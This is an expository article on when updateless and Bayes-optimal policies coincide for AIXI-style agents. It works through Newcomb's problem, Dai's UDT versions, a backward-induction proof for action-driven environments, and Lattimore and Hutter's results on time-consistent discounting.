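# When updateless and Bayes-optimal policies coincide for AIXI-style agents, and when predictors and copies separate them

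## What are AIXI, a Bayes-optimal policy and an updateless policy?

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) combined sequential decision theory, which covers how to act when the odds are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers how to predict when they are not. The agent starts with some degree of belief in every computable environment, revises those beliefs as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

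Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the online forum LessWrong in 2009 to fix decision theories that seemed to lead to bad choices in certain puzzles. An updateless agent also starts with beliefs about which world it inhabits, and it keeps judging its choices by those starting beliefs, whatever it later observes.

### The loop between agent and environment

In cycle k of Hutter's model, the agent outputs an action aₖ and the environment then returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The history is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… up to the present. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, including the many that will never occur. A chess player's policy, for example, would contain a reply to every line of play, most of which no opponent will ever try. Two policies can therefore behave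 identically on an actual run and still differ greatly in what they prescribe after other histories.

Hutter's definition of the environment is restrictive on exactly this point. The next percept depends on the history and the latest action, and on nothing else. Write h for the history so far. An environment μ is then a collection of probabilities

μ(e | h, a),

each the probability that percept e comes next if the agent takes action a after history h. The agent's policy π does not appear in the expression. If two policies π and π′ both fit the history h and both take action a now, the odds for the next percept are the same:

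P(e | h, a, π) = P(e | h, a, π′) = μ(e | h, a).

An environment with this property is action-driven. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. An action-driven environment can contain an opponent who records the agent's past moves and adapts to them, but it cannot respond to the part of the policy that the agent has not acted out.

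Environments without that restriction are policy-dependent, meaning that some percept also depends on what the policy would do after other histories. *UDT1.01*, a later recap of updateless decision theory, gives the example of a bank that uses a brain scanner to lend only to applicants who would repay. The bank's decision depends on what the applicant would do after receiving the loan, even when the bank refuses and that situation never arises. The same post represents an environment as a function that takes the history and the entire policy as inputs and returns probabilities for the next observation. The bank's scanner is a predictor, meaning a part of the environment that acts on a forecast of what the agent's policy would do.

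### The universal prior

Hutter's agent does not know μ, so it has to plan and also needs a prior, which is a set of starting weights over the environments it might be in.

Hutter takes every program q that a fixed universal computer can run and reads it as an environment: actions go in, percepts come out. The weight of q is

2^(−ℓ(q)),

where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. A program of 10 bits gets weight 1/1,024. One of 13 bits gets 1/8,192, an eighth as much, since each extra bit halves the weight. The formula has a simple origin in Solomonoff's work, where 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the chance that a run of fair coin flips spells out q. It puts a number on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, and yet it rules out no computable hypothesis in advance. Each program is deterministic, but randomness is no obstacle, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture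 of deterministic ones, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out.

From these weights comes a forecast. To find how strongly the agent expects percepts e₁…eₖ in response to actions a₁…aₖ, add up the weights of all the programs that would produce them:

ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every q that outputs e₁…eₖ when fed a₁…aₖ.

The mixture is ξ, and its weights form the universal prior. These weights do not add up to one, so ξ is a semimeasure. Hutter regards this as acceptable and easy to correct.

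The agent learns from each percept by discarding every program that would have output something else. The remaining programs keep their weights relative to each other. If the agent divides each by the total of the remaining weights, it gets its posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each environment predicted the percepts so far.

### AIXI as a maximiser of expected reward

Suppose the agent lives for m cycles. The value of a policy is its expected total reward r₁ + … + rₘ, averaged over environments by their weights in the agent's prior. A policy with the highest value is Bayes-optimal for that prior. The prior can be any distribution over environments, including one that puts all its weight on a single known environment. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the universal prior.

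Hutter's formula for AIXI gives one action at a time, and the agent applies it afresh in every cycle:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Each operation runs over the symbol in brackets after it, and the line is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, the formula multiplies the reward still to come by the weight of the programs that would produce that future. It then works backwards from the last cycle. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send, and each max picks the best action available at that point, until only the present action is left to choose. A chess program searches its game tree in much the same way, but with an opponent where AIXI has chance. The percepts up to cycle k−1 are the ones the agent has received, so only programs that agree with the history contribute. Hutter leaves out the division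 that would turn their weights into proper probabilities. The divisor is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action is best.

A toy case with two levers, two pulls and two candidate programs shows the calculation. In the first program, which is 3 bits long, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever always gives 0. In the second, which is 4 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The programs have weights 1/8 and 1/16, which become 2/3 and 1/3 after division by their sum. The first pull shows the agent which program it faces, so its second pull always earns 1. If it pulls left first, it ends with 2 with probability 2/3 and with 1 with probability 1/3, for an expected total of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. If it pulls right first, the expected total is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to pull left first, then stay with that lever after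 a 1 and switch after a 0.

After that first pull, the agent assigns probability 1 to one program and plans accordingly. AIXI chooses by updating evaluation, which means judging the next action and the later plan by their expected reward under the posterior.

AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Hutter describes it as closer to a formal definition than to an algorithm, although a cut-down approximation has learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker by trial and error. We can still use AIXI to compare two ways of choosing, because its definition determines every choice the agent makes (up to ties) once we fix the universal computer, the possible actions and percepts, and the lifetime.

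### Newcomb's problem and two older decision theories

The standard puzzle about predictors, Newcomb's problem, is older than AIXI. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent facing a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

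| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. The forecast has already been made, so the agent's act can't change the probability p that the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking only the opaque box, for every value of p.

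Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcome one should expect on learning that the agent performs it, so it uses ordinary conditional probabilities. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the expected return is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the theory favours taking one.

People still disagree about which answer is rational. Those who favour one box point out that one-boxers end up rich, and causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. As a compromise, a causal theorist can accept that a rational person who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor detects that disposition. The theorist can still hold that leaving the $1,000 behind is a mistake when the time comes. This view bears directly on updateless agents, since it implies that the best policy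 contains an act the agent has reason not to perform.

The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about how to account for the link between the agent's choice and the forecast. Updating plays no part in it, because the agent has seen nothing that reveals whether the million is there. An updateless theory still needs a way to account for that link.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers a decision algorithm S that has access to its own source code and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. S must return some output Y. Dai proposes comparing outputs by what would follow if S returned Y, rather than some alternative Z, on input X.

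If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S as a subroutine with that input will receive Y and continue from there. Dai also considers programs that never call S but contain a different subroutine with the same outputs. Since the two always agree, choosing S's output also determines what the other subroutine returns. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor could contain such a subroutine. In that case, the box is full if S outputs "one box", even though the prediction was made earlier.

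The physical world enters as one more program that has S running somewhere inside it. The agent does not know which program describes its world, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂, … and a utility function over how all of them run. If its preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, Dai notes, they reduce to a familiar form, a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the rule into compact notation. Let E stand for a complete record of how every program on the list runs, U(E) for the utility of that record, and M(X, Y, E) for the probability of that record if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is

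EU(Y) = Σ(E) M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

and the algorithm returns the Y for which this is largest.

The list of programs stays the same after the algorithm receives input X. If the algorithm finds that a program never calls it with input X and does not otherwise depend on its output for X, it can ignore that program, because the program contributes the same amount to every candidate output. Dai points out that the procedure does not require setting that program's probability to zero and rescaling the other probabilities.

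Ignoring irrelevant programs often has the same effect as Bayesian updating. Dai shows this with an urn of 5 red and 5 white balls, drawn one by one without replacement. Before each draw, an algorithm receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If the first ball is red, the algorithm receives the input "red". Its output on that input affects the score only in orderings that begin with red, so the other orderings are irrelevant to choosing it. The second ball is red in 4/9 of the orderings that begin with red, so returning 4/9 gives the highest average score. A Bayesian who conditions on the first ball being red also arrives at 4/9.

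Dai later found a flaw in this first version, now known as UDT1. Dai's post *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* restates the problem that exposed it. Two copies of the agent receive different inputs, the number 1 and the number 2, and each must pick option A or option B without communicating. They get $10 each if they pick different options and nothing otherwise. Under UDT1, the copy that sees "1" compares A with B, but which is better depends on what the algorithm returns on input "2", and vice versa. Because UDT1 chooses the best output for each input separately, it doesn't guarantee that the copies will pick different options.

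The revised version, UDT1.1, chooses the whole input-output map at once. Of the four possible maps, the two that send 1 and 2 to different options earn the copies a total of $20, and the two that send both to the same option earn nothing. This solves the problem because, in McAllister's statement of the rule, the search for the best map uses no input. Both copies therefore carry out the same calculation, and if they break ties in the same way, they choose the same map. Each copy looks up the entry for its own number only after choosing the map.

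An input-output map of this kind is a policy whose inputs are histories. UDT1.1 ranks policies by updateless evaluation, which judges a whole policy by its expected reward under the starting prior, regardless of what the agent has since observed. Computing this ranking is infeasible. In the set-up of *UDT1.01*, two actions, two possible observations and ten time steps already give 1,023 decision points and 2^1023 policies to compare.

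Dai's theory is less finished than Hutter's. The probabilities M come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a method, which nobody had, of estimating the logical consequences of one's own output. The theory is still under study. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines several versions of it while asking when agents would keep their own properties over time. For a comparison with AIXI, the gap is easy to close by specifying how each environment responds to each policy, as *UDT1.01* does, which leaves the subroutine nothing to estimate. The two agents can then have the same prior, the same rewards and the same list of possible worlds.

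From there, AIXI and an updateless agent differ in which worlds they still consider after an observation. AIXI discards every program that contradicts its history. An updateless agent sets a program aside only if the output it is now choosing makes no difference there, and a program that contradicts the history can still contain a predictor that responds to that output. In the urn example, this distinction doesn't affect behaviour, and Hutter notes that, with a fixed lifetime, choosing afresh in every cycle reproduces the policy that was best at the start. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a bet on a coin that has already landed, the distinction determines whether the agent hands over $100.

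## Why does planning once at the start give the same policy as replanning after each observation?

An agent that plans once chooses a whole policy before its first action and looks up every later action in it. An agent that replans chooses only its next action, using everything it has seen so far, and repeats the calculation in the next cycle. Hutter notes that in an uncertain environment, each cycle brings information that the agent did not have at the start. The agent that plans once can still act on this information, because its policy contains a response to every percept that might come. If the environment is action-driven and the agent's lifetime is fixed, the response chosen in advance is the same one the agent would choose by replanning, except that ties may be broken differently.

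### An example with a coloured light

Suppose an agent is in one of two environments, with prior weights of 0.7 for environment 1 and 0.3 for environment 2. A light comes on, and then the agent acts once. The light is green with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2; otherwise it is red. Action A pays 1 in environment 1 and nothing in environment 2. Action B pays 2 in environment 2 and nothing in environment 1. (In Hutter's cycle the action comes before the percept, so we can give the agent a first action that has no effect and let the light be the percept that follows.)

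There are four policies. The name AB means "A after green, B after red".

| Policy | Expected reward in environment 1 | Expected reward in environment 2 | Expected reward under the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| AB | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| BB | 0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

In environment 1, for example, the light is green 80% of the time, and A then gives a reward of 1, so policy AB averages 0.8. In environment 2, the light is red 80% of the time, and B then gives a reward of 2, so AB averages 1.6. Its average under the prior is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 1.04. The last column follows a general rule that Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*: a policy's value under a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of its values in each one.

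An agent that plans once picks AB. AA would do better in environment 1 and BB in environment 2, but the agent doesn't know which it is in. If it knew, it could expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.30. If it had to act without seeing the light, it could expect at most 0.70.

An agent that replans chooses its action after seeing the light. Green has a total probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so after a green light the posterior probability of environment 1 is 0.56/0.62 = 0.903. The expected reward is 0.903 for A and 0.12/0.62 = 0.194 for B, so the agent takes A. Red has a total probability of 0.38, so after a red light the posterior probability of environment 1 is 0.14/0.38 = 0.368. The expected reward is 0.368 for A and 0.48/0.38 = 1.263 for B, so the agent takes B. Its policy is therefore also AB.

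Putting the two calculations next to each other shows why they agree.

| Light and action | Contribution to the policy's value at the start | Expected reward once the light is on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green, A | 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.56 | 0.903 |
| Green, B | 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.12 | 0.194 |
| Red, A | 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.14 | 0.368 |
| Red, B | 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48 | 1.263 |

A policy's score at the start is the sum of one green number and one red number from the middle column. The right-hand column contains the same numbers divided by 0.62 in the green rows and by 0.38 in the red rows. Dividing two numbers by the same positive amount can't change which is larger, so the two agents rank A and B the same way after each light.

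### Splitting a policy's value at one history

The general proof assumes that the agent lives for m cycles and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. The prior weight of environment μ is w(μ). We need only consider deterministic policies because, as Hutter notes, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

Pick a history h that the policy π can reach. Its likelihood in environment μ, written μ(h), is the product of the probabilities that μ gives to the percepts in h, each conditional on the history up to that point and the latest action. The probability of reaching h, averaged over the prior, is

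W(h) = Σ(μ) w(μ) · μ(h).

Now let G(μ, π, h) be the reward that the agent can expect from h until the end of its life if it is in environment μ and follows π. The value of the policy splits into two parts:

V(π) = C + Σ(μ) w(μ) · μ(h) · G(μ, π, h).

C is the reward from runs that never pass through h, plus any reward the agent collects on its way to h. In the example, if h is "green" and π is AB, C is the 0.48 that the policy earns after red, and the remaining part is 0.56.

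Let π′ be a second policy that differs from π only at h or after it. On any run that misses h, the two policies take the same actions. An action-driven environment responds to the same actions with the same odds, so both policies earn the same on those runs. They also take the same actions on the way to h, so they collect the same reward there and have the same chance of arriving. Therefore C and μ(h) are unchanged, and subtracting one value from the other leaves

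V(π′) − V(π) = Σ(μ) w(μ) · μ(h) · [G(μ, π′, h) − G(μ, π, h)].

This is the step where the proof requires the environment to be action-driven. If a percept on some other run depended on what the policy would do at h, changing the policy at h could change C, and then C would no longer cancel.

### Why updating does not reorder the options

The formula above still uses the prior weights, as an updateless agent would. An updating agent at h uses the posterior, which is

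w(μ | h) = w(μ) · μ(h) / W(h).

Multiplying both sides by W(h) gives w(μ) · μ(h) = W(h) · w(μ | h). In words, prior weight times likelihood equals the posterior times a number that is the same for every environment. If G(π, h) stands for the expected reward from h on, averaged over environments by their posterior weights, the difference between the two policies becomes

V(π′) − V(π) = W(h) · [G(π′, h) − G(π, h)].

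The left side is the updateless comparison, and the bracket on the right is the updating comparison. Since W(h) is positive, they have the same sign.

The two gains differ in size. After a red light, switching from A to B raises the expected reward by 1.263 − 0.368 = 0.895. From the start, the same switch turns AA into AB and raises the expected reward by 1.04 − 0.70 = 0.34, which is 0.38 × 0.895. A mistake after a one-in-a-thousand history may be disastrous for the agent that gets there but barely lower the value of the whole policy. It is still a mistake by both measures.

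AIXI is an especially simple case because its candidate environments are deterministic programs. This means μ(h) is always 1 or 0, and everything the discarded programs contribute to the policy's value belongs to C. AIXI's formula omits the divisor W(h). Hutter keeps a normalising constant in a later definition, but explains that it is there only so the result can be interpreted as an expected reward.

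### Backward induction

The argument so far covers a change at a single history. We can extend it to the agent's whole lifetime by converting an arbitrary policy π, one cycle at a time, into the policy ρ that the replanning agent follows.

1. Begin with cycle m, the last one. At every history of m − 1 cycles, replace π's action with ρ's. With no later choices to consider, ρ takes whichever action has the highest expected reward under the posterior. By the formula for V(π′) − V(π), a replacement of this kind can never lower the policy's value. If the policy does not lead to a particular history, the replacement there makes no difference.
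2. Move back to cycle m − 1 and do the same at every history of m − 2 cycles. The policy's later actions are now ρ's. When the replanning agent compares actions at this point, it already allows for the best choice it could make afterwards, so its action is the best one given those later actions. Again the policy's value cannot fall.
3. Continue back to cycle 1.

The replacements within a cycle don't interfere, because a single run can't pass through two different histories of the same length. After m rounds, π has become ρ, and none of the replacements has lowered its value. Since π could have been any policy, no policy has a higher value at the start than the one the replanning agent follows.

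Conversely, a policy with the highest value at the start is also optimal under the posterior at every history it reaches with positive probability. If a different continuation from such a history h were better by d under the posterior, switching to it would raise the value of the whole policy by W(h) · d, so the original policy would not have been the best. The planner and the replanner can therefore differ at these histories only where options tie, and Hutter settles ties by a fixed rule, taking the alphabetically first of the best policies. The value at the start does not constrain what the policy does at histories the policy never reaches.

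The proof also covers actions that the agent takes only to gain information. In a variant of the example, the light stays off unless the agent gives up c in reward in the first cycle. The agent can expect 0.70 without the light and 1.04 − c with it, since it will then play AB, so it should turn the light on if c is below 0.34. An agent that plans once finds this by comparing whole policies. The replanning agent in the proof finds it too, because it looks ahead to the end each time it replans. When it considers giving up c, it averages over the lights it might see, assuming it takes the best action after each.

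### Hutter's version of the result

In the 2003 article, Hutter defines the agent in what he calls functional form. In cycle k, the agent considers all policies that fit its history and scores each by its expected reward over the remaining cycles, using only the environments that also fit the history. It takes the next action of the best policy, discards the rest of that policy, and searches again in cycle k + 1. Equation (3) defines the resulting behaviour. Just after it, Hutter remarks that for a constant lifetime m, this behaviour coincides with the policy that maximises total expected reward from the start. The lifetime needs to be constant because an agent with a moving horizon would maximise a different sum of rewards in each cycle.

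The explicit form is the alternating chain of maxima and sums in AIXI's formula. By Theorem 5, the functional and explicit forms give the same actions, provided that the probability of a string of percepts in the explicit form is the total weight of the deterministic environments that would produce it. The theorem therefore only relates two ways of calculating a replanning agent's next action. The remark about a constant lifetime is needed to connect either of them to an agent that plans once. Hutter first states the theorem for an agent with a known prior, then extends it to every chronological semimeasure, meaning any weighting in which percepts never depend on later actions. The universal prior is one of these.

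For a proof, the article refers to earlier work. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, writes it out for an agent that has completed one cycle and has two left, and says that the general case is the same with messier notation. The rest of such an agent's policy consists of an action a₂ and a function a₃(·) that gives a third action for each possible percept e₂. With p standing for the probability of the last two percepts given the history and the actions, the best policy achieves

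max(a₂) max(a₃(·)) Σ(e₂) Σ(e₃) (r₂ + r₃) · p.

In this expression, the agent chooses its complete set of replies before it averages over percepts. Hutter then exchanges the second maximum with the first sum:

max(a₂) Σ(e₂) max(a₃) Σ(e₃) (r₂ + r₃) · p.

Now the agent chooses its reply to each percept separately. The exchange is valid because the function can take a different value for each e₂, and the term for a given e₂ depends only on the reply to that percept. In the coloured light example, the largest total among the four policies is 1.04, which is the sum of the larger green number, 0.56, and the larger red number, 0.48.

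The exchange also greatly reduces the computation. The ten-step set-up in *UDT1.01* has 2^1023 policies to compare. In an action-driven environment, an agent can instead work backwards and compare the two actions at each history. With two actions and two observations per step, and past actions counted as part of the history, this takes 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 comparisons.

### Bayesian prediction from an updateless agent

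*Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates the same result for an updateless algorithm with an urn example. After a first red ball, the algorithm and a Bayesian both give 4/9 as the probability that the second ball is red.

Counting the orderings shows why. The five red and five white balls can come out in 252 equally likely colour orders, of which 126 begin with red. In 56 of those the second ball is also red, and in 70 it is white. If the algorithm returns p on the input "red", that choice contributes

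(56/252) · log p + (70/252) · log(1 − p)

to its average score at the start. A Bayesian who has seen the first red ball would instead maximise

(56/126) · log p + (70/126) · log(1 − p).

The second expression is twice the first because the chance of starting with red is one half. Both reach their maximum at p = 56/(56 + 70) = 4/9. C includes the scores from the 126 orderings that begin with white.

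Dai gives a sample run in which the balls come out as two reds, two whites, three reds and three whites. The predictions for red are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, followed by 0 for each of the last three balls. Each prediction is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The total score is log₂(1/252) ≈ −7.98, and any other order would have given the same total, because the probabilities assigned to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252.

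Dai also describes a crude way to find these predictions by planning once. The planner generates many random functions from histories to predictions, calculates the average score the algorithm would get by using each one, and keeps the best. That function is likely to be close to the Bayesian one, although the search never conditions on any ball.

But the urn is an easy test, because the order of the balls does not depend on the predictions. Hutter calls such environments passive, and they are a special case of action-driven ones. The proof also applies where actions change what comes next, as when the agent pays to switch on the light.

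### Bellman's principle and the two forms of analysis

Backward induction is the standard method of dynamic programming, the field that the mathematician Richard Bellman founded in the 1950s. Bellman's principle of optimality is that, whatever state an optimal policy's first decision leads to, the remaining decisions must be optimal from that state on. In the notation used here, if V*(h) is the highest reward the agent can expect from h onwards, and ξ(e | h, a) is the probability it gives to percept e after taking action a at h, then

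V*(h) = max(a) Σ(e) ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V*(hae)],

where r is the reward in e and V* is zero once the last cycle is over.

In textbook applications, a state is something like a board position, which can recur. Hutter matches his model to Bellman's equations by treating each complete history as a state. No state then occurs twice in the agent's lifetime, but the environment's behavior can depend on everything that has happened, and its rules can change over time.

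Statisticians have older names for these two approaches. In a normal-form analysis, they choose a decision rule, which assigns an act to every possible data set, by minimizing expected loss before seeing any data. In an extensive-form analysis, they wait for the data and choose the act with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. For a Bayesian dealing with nature, both analyses give the same acts, because the probability of the data cancels from the comparison just as W(h) does.

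Game theorists use the same two names, but in games the two kinds of planning don't always give the same policy. A shop may keep newcomers away if they know it would start a ruinous price war against any that opened. Once a newcomer has opened, though, the price war is no longer worth fighting. Nature's moves, by contrast, don't depend on a strategy that the player has not carried out.

### Dynamic consistency and the case for conditioning

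An agent is dynamically consistent if it never wants to depart from its earlier plan merely because it has reached a situation the plan already covered. The proof shows that a Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed lifetime is dynamically consistent in every action-driven environment. Such an agent can still have much to regret. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action determines whether all the agent's rewards will be 1 or 0, and the good action is different in each of the two possible environments. An agent that gives these environments probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 will choose the action that works in the likelier one. With probability 0.4, it will then receive only zero rewards, and it knows this from the first percept. It may wish it had chosen differently, but nothing it could do now would be better than what its policy already prescribes.

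Conversely, suppose that after h the agent judged its options with weights v(μ). To stick to its original plan whatever the rewards might be, it would have to rank every pair of continuations as it would with the weights w(μ) · μ(h). Two sets of weights that agree on every such comparison must be proportional, so v(μ), normalized to add up to one, is the posterior.

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive an agent's inner workings from requirements on its behaviour. The agent must make its predictions by choosing a computer program, and its choices must be consistent enough to amount to acting on probabilities. Its initial choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on the rewards at stake. The last principle, time consistency, requires that a new observation not change the agent's choice of program if the program's output agrees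 with the observation and the rewards still concern the same data. Sunehag and Hutter derive conditioning from this principle and point out that without time consistency the agent could later change its mind about its initial beliefs. They apply these principles first to sequence prediction, then discuss extending them to AIXI.

In the coloured-light example, suppose an agent breaks the rule. It plans AB at the start, but leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 after seeing a red light. It then rates A at 0.70 and B at 0.60, so it takes A. In effect it follows AA, and its expected reward falls from 1.04 to 0.70. This agent fails to update, but it isn't updateless in Dai's sense. An updateless agent choosing its output for the input "red" still takes account of how often each environment would send that input, so it compares 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 with 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 and picks B.

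An agent that is updateless in Dai's sense considers how its policy affects any program that simulates it, as well as the effects of its own actions. Fixing a policy in advance is not enough to make an agent updateless in this sense. If an agent computes its entire policy at the start and never reconsiders it, but assumes that the policy affects the world only through the agent's actions, then by the proof above it behaves just like an agent that replans every cycle.

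Under the narrower assumption, planning and replanning are both forms of causal decision theory, because they vary the agent's actions and hold fixed the probabilities of everything those actions do not cause. Such an agent gets the same outcome whether it chooses whole policies or single actions, and it has no reason to want a different way of choosing. But this stability depends on the assumption. Demski and colleagues point out that in Newcomb's problem, an agent using causal decision theory would not choose to keep using it.

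## Which other assumptions does the result need?

An action-driven environment is not enough for planning and replanning to agree. The proof also assumed that the relative weights the agent gives to future rewards never change, that its probabilities add up to one, and that it maximises an expectation under a single prior. Any of these assumptions can fail even without a predictor or a copy in the environment, and the agent may then abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

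### A horizon that moves with the agent

Hutter's agent adds up rewards through a fixed last cycle m. Many practical agents instead look a set number of cycles ahead, as a chess program does when it searches to a fixed depth. For such an agent, the last cycle it counts becomes one cycle later each time it acts.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of how badly this can turn out. The agent can collect a single reward, which grows as the agent waits, from 1/2 in cycle 1 to 2/3 in cycle 2 and t/(t + 1) in cycle t. The agent counts only rewards in the present cycle and the next.

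| Cycle | Collect now | Wait, then collect in the next cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 101/102 |

In cycle 1, the agent plans to wait once and then collect 2/3. In cycle 2, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 in the next cycle, so it waits again. The advantage of waiting shrinks but never disappears, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. It would have received 2/3 if it had fixed its policy in cycle 1. The agent changes its plan because it gives the cycle 3 reward no weight in cycle 1 and full weight in cycle 2.

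Lattimore and Hutter write d(k, t) (in slightly different notation) for the weight that an agent in cycle k gives to a reward in cycle t. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent's preferred policies in different cycles agree about all the histories still ahead. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

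As the agent gets older, its weights on the remaining cycles may therefore change only by a common factor. In cycle 1, the agent in the example gives cycles 2, 3 and 4 the weights 1, 0 and 0. In cycle 2, it gives them the weights 1, 1 and 0, which are not a multiple of the first set.

The condition is sufficient because, as with W(h), a common positive factor doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. To show that it is necessary, Lattimore and Hutter offer the agent a choice between a reward at one date and a reward at another. If the ratio of the two dates' weights changes as the agent ages, they can choose reward sizes that make its preference flip. Many people, for example, prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

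A fixed lifetime meets the condition, since every reward up to cycle m has weight 1 at every age. With m = 10, the agent waits until cycle 10 and collects 10/11. Geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a constant γ below 1 for each cycle of delay, meets it too. With γ = 0.9, collecting in cycles 1 to 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 as valued in cycle 1, so the agent plans to collect in cycle 3. In cycle 3, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting one more cycle is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent collects as planned. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent rule among those that depend on the delay alone. If the weights can depend on the date, the agent can start with any weights, provided it keeps them.

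Discounting also extends the result to agents with no last cycle. An immortal agent that doesn't discount has no best policy when it faces a growing reward, because whichever cycle it picks, the next one gives a larger reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a reward of this kind as a warning example. An optimal policy exists if the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. The comparison at a single history works as before once we multiply each reward by its weight.

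What should an agent do if it knows that its weights will change? It can treat its later self as another player in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 in cycle 1 and then nothing, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, it chooses in cycle 2 between a reward of 3 at once and a reward of 1 followed by 3 in cycle 3. Its weights in cycle 1 are 2, 1 and 2 for the three cycles, so it values the three possible outcomes like this:

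- stopping with 4: 2 × 4 = 8
- going on and taking 3 at once: 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5
- going on and taking 1, then 3: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9

But in cycle 2, its weights for cycles 2 and 3 are 3 and 1, so taking 3 immediately is worth 9, while taking 1 and then 3 is worth only 6. An agent that trusts itself to follow the plan it first valued at 9 ends up with the outcome it first valued at 5. An agent that foresees the change stops with 4, which it values at 8. It would also give up some reward to bind its later self, even though no predictor rewards it for doing so.

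*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as an artefact of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions, and avoids the problem by fixing a finite lifetime. That description fits the agent that ends up with 5, but not the agent that stops with 4, which anticipates its actions correctly and still can't get the outcome it values most.

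Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the agent's loss by adding up how much its weights change over time, so rounding errors hardly matter, nor does cutting off a consistent rule at a great enough depth. The agent with the two-cycle horizon is much less consistent, since its weights change by a total of 1 in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious trouble seems rare among game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, presumably because few games contain a prize that grows like this one.

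### Unreached histories and ties

Planning and replanning have to agree only at histories that the policy reaches. In the version of the coloured-light example where the agent gives up reward to switch on the light, seeing the light is worth 0.34. If switching it on takes away 0.5, the best policy leaves the light off and takes action A, for an expected reward of 0.70. That policy could prescribe B after a green light and A after a red light, the worst combination, and its value would still be 0.70. An agent that replans would choose A after green and B after red if it ever saw the light, perhaps because a fault had made it press the switch.

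A history can also be unreachable because the prior gives its percepts probability zero. An updating agent would have no posterior there, because Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. AIXI never has this problem, because every finite sequence of percepts is the output of some program.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, count a policy as optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value after every history, including those that its own actions rule out. The backward induction in the proof already finds such a policy. Under this stricter definition, planning and replanning can differ only where two actions tie.

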